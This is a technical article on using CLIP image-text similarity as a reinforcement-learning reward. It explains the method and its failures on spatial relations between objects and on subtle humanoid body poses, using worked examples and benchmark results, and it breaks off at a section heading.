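# Failure modes of CLIP-based reward models: spatial relations, body poses and unrealistic renderings

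## How image-text similarity is used as a reward

A CLIP-based reward model turns a written description of a task into a reward for reinforcement learning. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known image-text model, a neural network that scores how well an image and a text match. The model scores each picture of the agent against a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the agent learns whatever behaviour raises the score. This removes the need to write a reward function by hand or pay people to rate the agent's behaviour.

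But the agent learns only from the score, which does not always reflect how well it does the task. The score tends to be less reliable when the task depends on where objects are, when correct and incorrect body poses look similar, or when a simulator's images look little like the photographs CLIP was trained on.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints. The agent takes an action, such as applying a force to each joint. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over a rollout. Most algorithms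 give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1.

Some tasks have an obvious reward. The standard task for the humanoid figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo is to stand up, and the height of its centre of mass works well enough as a reward. Sitting in the lotus position has no such simple measure. One alternative is a reward model, whose output serves as the reward, but training one on human feedback is expensive. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) proposed using CLIP as the reward model without further training. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP gets no examples of the task.

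### How CLIP scores an image against a sentence

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The encoders learned to produce comparable embeddings from 400 million images with accompanying text, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected from the internet. Their method is contrastive: it teaches the model which text belongs to which image by setting true pairs against false ones. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of image and text, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs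 and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong combinations. Writing c(i, j) for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(c(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(c(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a learned number that controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. A matching term runs the comparison the other way, from each text to all the images, and the total loss averages the two.

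Adding the same constant to every cosine leaves this loss unchanged, so training does not give any particular score a meaning. In practice, the scores cluster together. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators by reinforcement learning, reports that the lowest CLIP score among all the trained checkpoints it evaluates is 0.26. It attributes the clustering to image and text embeddings occupying separate cones in the shared space, which confines their cosines to a narrow positive band. A score of 0.3 alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether a picture shows what the sentence describes.

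The contrastive training task is also rather different from scoring rewards. Most of the wrong texts in a batch describe unrelated pictures, so recognizing the general subject is often enough to reject them. In a reinforcement learning run, the model compares one fixed sentence with millions of frames of the same robot against the same background, many of which differ by only a few joint angles.

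### The CLIP reward and the training loop

Let l be the task sentence and ψ(s) the image that the simulator renders of state s. The CLIP reward is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

R(s) = CLIP_L(l) · CLIP_I(ψ(s)) / ( ‖CLIP_L(l)‖ ‖CLIP_I(ψ(s))‖ )

where CLIP_L is the text encoder and CLIP_I the image encoder. By 2025 the idea was established enough for *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, to present it in general form, with either a sentence or an image as the goal.

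Rocamonde and colleagues fitted this reward into standard algorithms, chiefly Soft Actor-Critic, which suits continuous actions such as joint forces. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Before training starts, the text encoder embeds the task sentence. This happens once.
2. The current policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores each transition (state, action, next state) without a reward.
3. When enough transitions have accumulated, the image encoder embeds the rendered frames as a batch, and the program computes the cosine similarity of each frame with the stored sentence embedding.
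4. The transitions, now with rewards attached, go into a replay buffer, from which the algorithm draws samples to update the policy.
5. The updated policy collects new transitions, and the cycle repeats.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid for 10 million steps, in 100-step episodes, with 3,200 frames per batch. Four GPUs shared the rendering and the CLIP computations. The researchers then evaluated the saved version of the policy with the highest training reward. Because they used the CLIP score both to train the policy and to choose which version to evaluate, a flaw in the score would affect both steps.

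Since the sentence stays the same, only differences in score between states can affect what the agent learns. Suppose that every frame scores 0.30, except that kneeling frames score 0.31. Over 100 steps, with no discounting, every policy collects at least 30, and a policy that kneels all the time collects 31. The 30 doesn't affect which policy is best because every policy receives it, so the entire training signal is the remaining 1. *FuRL* (2024), which studies "fuzzy" rewards from image-text models in robot tasks, also aims to rank states correctly relative to each other and does not depend on absolute reward values.

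This argument holds only for episodes of fixed length, because the constant matters a great deal if an episode can end early. In CartPole, an exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, the standard version ends the episode once the pole tips too far. Any positive reward, even a meaningless one, then favours keeping the pole up, because longer episodes yield more total reward. CLIP scores are nearly always positive, so success under those rules would have been no evidence about CLIP. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the early ending.

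The formula also scores one frame at a time, so it can reward a kneeling pose but not the act of kneeling down, or of doing two things in the right order. Rewarding those would need an encoder that takes in several frames.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, worked at Google DeepMind on a variant that makes the comparison explicit. They scored each frame against the goal sentence and against a fixed set of sentences describing other goals, then converted the scores into probabilities:

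p = exp(f(o) · g(l)/τ) / Σ exp(f(o) · g(l′)/τ)

Here f(o) is the embedding of the frame, g(l) is the embedding of the goal sentence, and the sum runs over the candidate sentences l′. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. Anything about a frame that raises its similarity to all the sentences equally cancels out of the fraction. Because the episode ends as soon as the reward is 1, a false match gives the agent full credit for a goal it has not reached and stops it from continuing.

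### Goal-baseline regularization

An image embedding reflects details irrelevant to the task, such as the floor, the lighting or the camera angle. If one of these changes as the robot moves, the score changes too. To correct for this, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularization, which uses a neutral baseline description alongside the goal description. For the kneeling task, the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline embedding to the goal embedding should correspond roughly to kneeling, and the correction discounts features of the frame that lie outside that direction.

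Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the frame, each scaled to length 1. Let proj(s) be the projection of s onto the line through b and g, meaning the point on that line closest to s. The regularized reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the projection drops out and R = 1 − ½‖s − g‖². Because s and g have length 1, ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2(s · g), so R = s · g, which is the plain cosine similarity. For other values of α, splitting s − g into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it gives

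R = 1 − ½‖proj(s) − g‖² − ½(1 − α)²‖s − proj(s)‖²

The last term shrinks as α grows and disappears at α = 1, where the reward depends only on the frame's position along the line from baseline to goal.

An example with three dimensions, instead of CLIP's hundreds, shows how much this can change. The two sentences have embeddings g = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and two frames have embeddings s₁ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and s₂ = (0.7, 0.5, 0.51). The third coordinate represents something neither sentence mentions, such as the colour of the floor.

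| α | Reward of s₁ | Reward of s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

With the plain cosine, s₂ scores higher than s₁. At full strength, s₁ projects to (0.96, 0.12, 0), four-fifths of the way from b to g, while s₂ projects to (0.82, 0.54, 0), only a tenth of the way, so s₁ scores higher. The order already flips at α of about 0.22. It flips because s₁ resembles the goal more than the baseline, with cosines of 0.60 and 0.48, while s₂ has a cosine of 0.70 with the goal but 0.86 with the baseline. Frame s₂ had the higher plain score because it looks like a robot in general, not because it looks like a kneeling one in particular.

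The reversal is an improvement only if the direction from b to g captures the task. That direction comes entirely from the text encoder. If the frames of a successful rollout differ from other frames mainly in some other direction, strong regularization discards the useful part of the signal. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure of the direction and treated α as a setting to tune. They found most intermediate values better than either extreme, although their main humanoid results use α = 0.

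*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related correction with an image as the baseline. Its score is 0.7 times the frame's similarity to the goal sentence, minus 0.3 times its similarity to the first frame of the episode. This penalizes an agent for staying where it started. The first frame shows the actual floor, lighting and camera angle, which a sentence like "a humanoid robot" doesn't specify. But any visible departure from the start reduces the penalty, even one in the wrong direction.

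### Where the method came from

The idea developed over about two years. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, mostly specified goals with images. They compared the change since the start of a rollout with the change from an initial image to a goal image. When they used CLIP to pick out frames that showed a completed task in a simulated kitchen, 90.8% of the top-ranked frames were right with goal images from the same scene, but only 9.8% with text, compared with 11.4% for random choice. They also used similarity to internet images as the reward for learning from recorded rollouts, and the resulting policy reached about 91% of expert performance, compared with about 81% for straightforward imitation. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*,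 tried the plain product of CLIP's image and text embeddings as a reward. This worked for balancing a double pendulum but failed for pushing, stacking and placing objects, so they fine-tuned CLIP on automatically generated captions about object positions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained a video version, MineCLIP, on 640,000 narrated clips of the game Minecraft. Agents that learned from MineCLIP did about as well as agents with hand-written rewards, whereas agents that learned from the original CLIP never succeeded at any of the eight tasks that the game itself could check. The 2023 work showed, surprisingly, that the plain formula could teach a humanoid to kneel or do the splits without fine-tuning, provided the CLIP model was large enough.

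The formula is still in use, but it is no longer the leading approach. *MVR* (2026), a method that scores video from several viewpoints, includes the method of Rocamonde and colleagues as a comparison. Zhang and colleagues add their CLIP score to a hand-written reward. Computing the score takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for a model that first describes the frame in words. Because they combine the two rewards, their training gains show that CLIP similarity can help an existing reward, but not how well it would work alone. According to Liu, Jiang and colleagues in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), the mainstream approach now trains generative vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to predict rewards for robots. They argue that such models are better at answering whether a task has succeeded, and their own method asks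 that question once per promising rollout. It selects those rollouts using cosine similarity. A small image encoder, trained for the task, measures how close each frame is to a generated picture of success, and only rollouts that come close enough go to the larger model.

### Four causes of a failed run

An agent trained on a CLIP reward may fail at its task for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. CLIP's failure to recognise the goal is only one of them.

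The similarity score may rank wrong states above right ones, and further training then makes the agent reach the wrong states more reliably. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports high cosine scores for rollouts paired with deliberately altered instructions, both in the game Montezuma's Revenge and in a simple grid world. Using simulated reward models, the paper also finds that rewarding instructions the agent has not carried out slows learning more than giving no reward for instructions. A reward model that misses some successes may therefore be better than one that rewards failures.

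A score can also peak in the right place but be too flat or noisy to learn from. An agent that starts far from the goal needs some sign that it is getting closer. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with frames from successful robot rollouts at known stages of completion. Their score rose clearly from the first frame to the last in all six rollouts, but in only 13 of the 18 steps between neighbouring stages. It varied least in tasks with small objects. In one insertion task, the peg spans about 7 pixels of CLIP's 224 × 224 input image and fits inside one of the patches that the encoder divides the image into. Six rollouts are a small sample, but they illustrate how a reward can identify the finished task yet guide the agent poorly towards it. Rocamonde and colleagues found the same problem in MountainCar, a driving task, when they used its plain default graphics.

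A prompt can leave out part of what its writer meant. Rocamonde and colleagues judged their humanoid by stricter criteria than their prompts stated. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", both knees had to touch the floor, and the robot could not lose its balance or kneel in mid-air. If an agent satisfies the prompt but not the criteria, the prompt is incomplete, and a better image-text model would not necessarily fix that. Wording can matter even when the meaning is clear. Baumli and colleagues trained an agent to open apps on a simulated Android phone and got better results from descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", than from commands such as "Open [TASK]". They suspect that commands are a poor match for the image captions CLIP learned from.

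Finally, the humanoid's body may be unable to do the task. It could stand on one leg briefly, but it never did so for at least half of the time steps in a rollout, which was the threshold for success. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that the task may be very hard to learn, or even impossible, in the simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. If they are right, even a perfect reward would have produced the same 0% success rate, so the result can't be used to judge CLIP.

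Comparing the scores of failed rollouts with those of a few images that a person has confirmed as showing the goal can narrow down the cause of the failure. If the failed rollouts score as high or higher, the agent has optimised the reward it was given, and the fault lies in CLIP's ranking of the images or in the sentence describing the goal. Rewriting the sentence is an easy way to find out which. If the failed rollouts score lower, the agent never reached the states that the reward favours, either because the signal was too weak to guide it there or because its body could not get there. Training the same body on a hand-written reward for the same pose can distinguish these two causes. If that training succeeds, the body is capable of the pose and the CLIP signal was the obstacle.

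## Spatial relations between objects

When a robot has to put a mug on a table, both objects are usually in view from the first frame, and only their arrangement changes during the task. An image-text model that recognises the mug and the table but not how they are arranged gives every frame about the same score, so the agent can't learn the task from it. The scores still vary slightly for other reasons, such as how much of the mug the robot's arm hides, and the agent learns from that variation instead.

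CLIP recognises objects and colours reliably, but it does little better than guessing on tests of whether one object is to the left or right of another, or in front of or behind it.

### Why a match score can miss the arrangement

CLIP's contrastive training does little to make it encode where objects are. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, compare prepositions with dog breeds. A batch of 32,000 captions may well mention several dogs, so the model has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like to match captions to pictures. The same batch is very unlikely to contain two captions that differ only in a preposition, so a model that ignores "under" in "a dog under a table" can still match nearly every picture correctly.

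Captions also rarely mention positions. CLIP's own training set is not public, so Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images that other researchers used to train an open version of CLIP. The twelve spatial prepositions and phrases they looked for appear in about 0.2% of the captions. Excluding uses such as "under $25" lowers the share for "under" from 0.27% to 0.01%. "To the left of" appears in 0.0005%, or roughly ten thousand captions. Not all of these are useful, because "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture.

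### The What'sUp photographs

To measure the effect, Kamath and colleagues took 820 photographs of household objects for a benchmark called What'sUp. The photographs come in 205 sets of four, and each set shows the same two objects in four arrangements with almost nothing else changed. About half the photographs show an object on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. The others show one object in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. Some arrangements are deliberately unusual, such as a dog standing on a table, so a model can't do well by always choosing the typical one. For each photograph, the model scores four captions that differ only in the preposition, and the highest-scoring caption counts as its answer.

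CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31.0% and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 26.1%, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for people tested on a sample. The models do worse when they must choose correctly for both photographs of an opposing pair, such as "on" and "under", to earn a point. Guessing would earn about 6% of those points, but the two CLIP models earned between 0.5% and 2%. A model scores below chance on this measure if it tends to choose the same caption whatever the photograph shows.

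Kamath and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's image embeddings contain a general notion of "on" or "under". If they do, moving an object from under a table to on top of it should change the embedding in about the same way for a mug as for a bowl. So they took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. The result should be closer to the embedding of the bowl on the table than to those of the other three bowl photographs. This worked in 9% of 7,200 cases, averaged over four CLIP variants. The same test with colours (a red mug, a yellow mug and so on) worked in 61%. The 9% is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the bowl under the table is both part of the sum and one of the four candidates. If little of the difference between the two mug embeddings transfers to bowls, the result stays close to the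 embedding of the bowl under the table.

Newer image-text models score little better. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several on the table-and-chair half of What'sUp, where guessing again gives 25%. MetaCLIP reached 27.7%, DFN5B 28.9% and SigLIP2, released in 2025, 29.2%. Three versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle word order and composition reached between 31.1% and 34.6%. When Li and colleagues replaced each correct photograph with an unrelated one, CLIP's accuracy fell by one point, from 27.0% to 26.0%, and SigLIP2's by about four, from 29.2% to 24.8%.

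### Ranking images instead of captions

What'sUp tests whether a model can choose the right caption for a photograph from several, whereas a reward model has to score different frames against the same task sentence. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

| Photograph | Model A: "mug on table" | Model A: "mug under table" | Model B: "mug on table" | Model B: "mug under table" |
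|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the table | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Mug under the table | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Model A chooses "on" for both photographs, so it gets only one right. Its score for either caption would still work as a reward, because the matching photograph scores higher. Model B chooses the right caption both times, but an agent trained on its score for "mug on table" would put the mug under the table, which scores 0.29 instead of 0.25. A bias towards one caption therefore lowers the What'sUp result without harming the reward, while What'sUp doesn't detect a bias towards one image, which can make the reward favour the wrong arrangement.

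A simple caption bias, which would not affect an agent, explains little of CLIP's poor result on What'sUp. Kamath and colleagues checked for one by estimating each caption's average score over photographs from other sources and subtracting it. Accuracy went from 31.0% to 30.0% for ViT-B/32 and from 26.1% to 28.2% for ViT-L/14.

*ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill et al., 2022) includes an older experiment that tests the reward case directly. It uses images generated in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes with spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours. Each test item pairs a phrase, such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder", with two images, only one of which fits. The model passes if it scores that image higher. In a control version, the phrase just lists the objects, so the model only has to recognise which objects are present.

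Across six CLIP models, accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 51.5% on the spatial phrases, where guessing gives 50%, and from 94.3% to 97.4% on the control phrases. The models clearly handled the rendered images, shapes and colours, so this is strong evidence that the relation itself is the problem. Each version had 227 items, which gives a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a true accuracy much above 58% on the spatial phrases is unlikely for any of the six. Model size made no visible difference, with ViT-L/14 scoring 50.7%.

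Rewording the caption can help a little. Kamath and colleagues noticed that "background" is about four times as common in LAION-2B captions as all the spatial prepositions they studied combined. On photographs of one object behind another, two CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 52% accuracy with captions that used "behind" and 67% with captions that put an object "in the background" (chance is 50%). This is easy to try in a reward model, but they found no other spatial word common enough to help in the same way.

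### Agents trained on placement tasks

Agents trained with CLIP rewards have mostly failed at tasks that depend on how objects are arranged, as expected if the reward hardly responds to arrangement. Mahmoudieh and colleagues found in 2022 that the plain CLIP reward failed for pushing and stacking. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues as a baseline on seven simulated tasks. Agents trained with it solved only CartPole and struggled to open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, sweep a cube into a hole, fold cloth, straighten a rope and carry a glass of water to a target without spilling.

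The experiment rules out some other explanations for the failures. For the drawer, ball and cube tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in the images so that its arm could not hide the objects or affect the score. The policies received the simulator's exact state instead of images, and every method used the same learning settings, so only the reward differed. Wang and colleagues' own method trains a reward model on a generative vision-language model's judgments of which of two images is closer to the goal. On six of the seven tasks, this method did at least as well as a reward model trained on comparisons from the simulator's true reward. The robots could therefore do most of these tasks, and their failures on them came from the CLIP reward.

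Wang and colleagues also computed CLIP scores along expert runs that completed the drawer, ball and cube tasks. The scores were generally noisy, although they should have risen as the drawer opened or the cube approached the hole. *FuRL* reports a similar problem with LIV, an image-text model developed for robot control. To fix this, it adjusts the reward during training. In the run it plots, the adjusted reward was generally higher near the goal than the original.

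These results are weaker evidence about spatial relations than the CLEVR test. Opening a drawer changes only a small part of the image, and a simulated table looks unlike most web photographs, so a CLIP reward could fail for either reason. The baseline numbers are also uncertain, because *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the CLIP baseline with the same code and got better performance than Wang and colleagues had reported.

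### Is the failure unavoidable?

CLIP may miss spatial relations because of its training data, in which case better data could fix the failure. Or the failure may be built into any model that compares one image embedding with one text embedding by their cosine. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that it is built in. They list conditions that an ideal embedding space should meet and offer a proof that no space can meet them all.

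To capture basic content, CLIP must score an image of a mug and a bowl as more similar to "mug" than to the name of any absent object. Embeddings of images of one object in different places must also be more alike than those of images of different objects. To capture spatial relations, CLIP must give different embeddings to images of the same objects in different arrangements, and images that share an arrangement must be closer than images that don't.

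The proof begins with an image that contains two objects. Let m and b be the embeddings of a mug alone and a bowl alone, and let u be the embedding of an image with both. Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector u that maximizes

u · m + u · b − Σ u · o

where the sum runs over the embeddings o of all other objects. They assume that the object embeddings point in all directions evenly, so that together they add up to about zero. Then −Σ o is about m + b, the whole expression is about 2u · (m + b), and the best u points in the direction of m + b. That direction depends on which objects are present and not on where they are.

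Information about the arrangement therefore has to go into a small extra part, at right angles to the direction the images share. Call this part a, and consider three images:

1. The mug is left of the bowl, and both are in the left half of the frame.
2. The mug is right of the bowl, and both are in the left half.
3. The mug is left of the bowl, and both are in the right half.

Image 1 shares its location with image 2 and its relation with image 3. The spatial conditions therefore require both a₁ · a₂ > 0 and a₁ · a₃ > 0.

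To find each a, the proof maximizes another sum: the image's similarity to the sentences that are true of it, minus its similarity to those that are false. Let t₁ stand for "the mug is on the left", t₂ for "the bowl is on the left" and t₃ for "the mug is left of the bowl". Up to a scale factor, the result is

a₁ = t₁ + t₂ + t₃

a₂ = t₁ + t₂ − t₃

a₃ = −t₁ − t₂ + t₃

So a₃ is −a₂, which makes a₁ · a₃ equal to −(a₁ · a₂). The two dot products can't both be positive, so the proof concludes that no suitable space exists.

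But this conclusion is too strong. The conditions are inequalities, which require only that one similarity exceed another. The proof replaces them with the requirement that an embedding maximize one sum for the pair of objects and another for the arrangement. An embedding can satisfy all the inequalities without maximizing either sum.

The three images show this. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ lie in a plane, with a₂ and a₃ each 60 degrees from a₁ on opposite sides, then a₁ · a₂ and a₁ · a₃ are both 0.5, as the spatial conditions require. Suppose also that the part of the text embedding that describes arrangement points along a₂ for the two location sentences and along a₃ for the relation sentence.

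| Image | Match with the location sentences | Match with "the mug is left of the bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 |

Every sentence scores higher with the two images it describes than with the one it doesn't. The contradiction came from forcing image 3 to be the exact opposite of image 2, which the conditions don't require.

Cosine similarity can represent a spatial relation well enough for a reward, even with a simple scheme. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions for each kind of object, one for whether it is present and another, with smaller values, for its horizontal position. The sentence "the mug is left of the bowl" gets a negative entry in the mug's position dimension and a positive entry in the bowl's, so its cosine similarity with the image rises as the mug moves left relative to the bowl. With hundreds of dimensions, this scheme could cover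 only a few hundred kinds of object, so the size of the embedding is a constraint.

### Small models that learn left and right

Ordinary contrastive training can also produce such a space, at least in a very simple setting. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small image and text encoders from scratch with CLIP's loss. Each image is a row of ten pixels, and each object is a single pixel with a number for its type. The captions state which object is on the left. A typical run had 20 types of object. The training data showed all 20 types individually but included pairs from only 15 of them. The test used pairs of the other five.

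The models learned to match these unseen pairs with the right captions. Accuracy was high when training included enough types of object, but adding more layouts made little difference. A version with 4 × 4 images reached 98% accuracy on unseen pairs.

Yamamoto and colleagues also worked out how the image encoder does this. A transformer has several attention heads, and each sets how much weight every part of the image gets. In the trained models, some heads gave more weight to whichever object was further right, and others to whichever was further left, largely regardless of its type. This preference came from the numbers that encode each pixel's position. When the researchers removed the contribution of these numbers, accuracy on unseen pairs fell to about 50%, but the model could still recognise which two objects were present. Full-size CLIP models show the same pattern on CLEVR.

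These models show that a reward model that scores by cosine similarity can do both things it needs to do, which are to recognise objects and tell left from right. They do not formally refute Kang and colleagues' proof, because Yamamoto and colleagues did not test all of its conditions.

The training data was much more helpful than web captions, though. Every caption for a two-object image stated the relation correctly. By a rough count, a caption's reverse appeared in the same batch one time in five, so the model often had to tell "17 is on the left of 19" from "19 is on the left of 17", which is almost never necessary when training on web data.

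Adding such choices to web data has not been enough so far. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 4 million LAION captions that contain prepositions, and added a wrong version of each caption with the opposite preposition. The models learned to narrow the options down to the right caption and its opposite, but could not reliably choose between them. One possible reason is that many of the original captions use prepositions that don't describe the picture, so the altered caption is no worse than the original. Fine-tuning on 300,000 cleaner examples, with captions generated from the known positions of objects in photographs, raised accuracy by 14.6 points on two benchmarks built the same way but lowered it by 4.3 points on What'sUp. The improvement did not carry over to new kinds of photograph, and simulator images would probably differ even more from the training data.

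### Reading positions from image patches

Another approach keeps CLIP's encoders unchanged and changes how the score uses their output. The image encoder computes an embedding for each patch of an image, but the standard score uses only one embedding for the whole image. Each patch has a known position, so a score that compares patch embeddings with individual words can account for where each object is.

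Kang and colleagues do this with what they call dense cosine similarity maps. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every word or word fragment in the caption and every patch in the image. This gives a grid with one row per word and one column per patch.
2. Replace the rows for words such as "left of", which match no particular patch, with fixed patterns of random numbers. Each pattern acts as a label for one relation.
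3. Feed the grid to a small neural network with two convolutional layers, which outputs a score.
4. Train only that network, on about 20,000 examples.

On What'sUp, the method scored 62.6% when trained on synthetic images and 63.7% when trained on photographs. The underlying CLIP model, ViT-B/16, scored 30.5% on its own. Fine-tuning CLIP itself on the same synthetic images gave 25.5%, and training a network to score the two summary embeddings gave 25.4%. The improvement therefore depends on the patches, not just on the extra training data. Removing the relation labels lowered the method's accuracy to 48.6%.

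Li and colleagues use a method that needs no training. For each object in the caption, they find the image patches that match its name and compute their average position, weighted by how well each patch matches. The score is the signed distance between the two objects along the relevant axis. For "the mug is left of the bowl", it is positive if the mug is further left than the bowl and negative if it is further right. Swapping the two objects in the caption reverses the sign, so the two captions get different scores unless the objects' positions coincide along that axis.

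They tried two versions. In the default, words compete for patches, so a patch that counts strongly towards one object counts less towards the other. In the alternative, the method locates each object separately. On the table-and-chair half of What'sUp, the choice makes a large difference:

| Image-text model | Standard score | Words compete for patches | Each object located separately |
|---|---|---|---|
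| CLIP | 27.0% | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| MetaCLIP | 27.7% | 26.7% | 52.7% |
| DFN5B | 28.9% | 27.0% | 63.2% |
| SigLIP2 | 29.2% | 74.3% | 80.4% |

The tabletop half is easier because the objects are similar in size, and Li and colleagues used a two-choice version of it. The four models got between 51% and 54% with the standard score and at least 93% with both versions of the new score. Qwen3.6-27B, a generative vision-language model, scored even higher, 99.4%, on the table-and-chair photographs. But the default version of the patch method, run on SigLIP2, takes only about 9% of Qwen3.6-27B's running time, which matters when a reward model has to score millions of frames.

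Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder retains spatial direction but that the standard score does not extract it. This is true of the patches, although their positions come from the grid rather than the embeddings. The results show that CLIP-like models can recognise an object well enough to locate it, but not that the summary embedding, which is all a standard CLIP reward uses, contains the direction in a usable form.

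Both groups tested their methods on captioned images, not on agents. The distance between two objects is attractive as a reward because it changes gradually as an object moves, which gives the agent a signal to follow. But an agent rewarded for how far a mug is to the left of a bowl does best by pushing the mug as far left as it can, so the reward should stop growing once the relation holds. "In the hole" is harder to reward because the cube should end up in the same place as the hole, not to one side of it. Positions are also measured in the camera's image, so "left" means the viewer's left, even if the instruction means the robot's.

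## Body poses

A pose is also an arrangement of parts, but a reward model can often recognise one without locating each limb. A kneeling figure, for example, has a very different outline from a standing one, and its pose has a common one-word name. Crossing the arms of a standing figure changes little more than the position of its forearms. Simulated humanoids trained with CLIP rewards have learned several poses that change the whole outline, but have done much worse with poses that change only a small part of it.

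### The eight humanoid tasks

The main evidence comes from Rocamonde and colleagues, who trained MuJoCo's humanoid on eight poses. They described each pose in one sentence, the first they tried, and used ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time. They also changed the scene's colours and the camera position, which had made kneeling easier to learn.

For each pose, the researchers took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward across four random seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random choices). One author watched 100 rollouts of that policy and recorded whether the humanoid held the pose for about 0, 25, 50, 75 or all 100 steps of each. A rollout counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the steps.

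| Pose | Prompt, after "a humanoid robot" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing up | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
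| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |

Each percentage describes a single policy. At a rate of 100%, the chosen policy holds the pose reliably, but the other three seeds may have failed. At 0%, another seed may have found the pose but received a lower CLIP score for it.

Rocamonde and colleagues describe their rating procedure as very basic and possibly biased, and published videos so that others could check it. Bias is unlikely to explain a rate of 0% or 100%. The 64% rate for hands on hips is less certain because it probably includes more borderline rollouts.

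### Why three of the poses failed

The pass criteria for these poses were fairly strict. For "hands on hips", the humanoid had to stand with both hands at the base of its hips, not on its chest. For "arms crossed", its arms had to cross, and touching hands did not count. For "standing on one leg", it had to balance with only one foot on the floor. The exclusions suggest that some agents put their hands on their chest or touched their hands together. If so, the reward taught agents to move their arms roughly the right way but did not distinguish a near miss from the correct pose.

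Rocamonde and colleagues think that both arm poses look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to distinguish them from it. The success with raised arms fits this explanation. That pose also differs from standing only in the arms, but raised arms extend above the head and change the body's outline, whereas crossed arms lie in front of the torso.

The failed runs do not prove the explanation, though, because an agent can fail to learn a pose that CLIP scores correctly. Suppose plain standing scores 0.300 per step, standing with crossed arms 0.302 and lying on the floor 0.270. Over 100 steps, crossing its arms earns the humanoid an extra 0.2, but falling halfway through loses it 1.5 plus half of that extra 0.2. If trying to cross its arms makes it fall in more than one additional rollout out of eight, it earns more by leaving them alone. With enough practice it could learn to cross its arms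 without falling, but early in training it would earn more by not trying.

The humanoid's body may also cause some failures. The humanoid can put its hands on its hips, since it did so in 64 rollouts. There is no such evidence that it can cross its arms, because Rocamonde and colleagues did not report training it to do so with a hand-written reward. They suspect that its round feet, rather than CLIP, explain its failure to stand on one leg.

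A badly worded prompt is a less likely cause, because Rocamonde and colleagues tried other prompts and learning settings for all three poses without major improvement.

### Regularization on the failed poses

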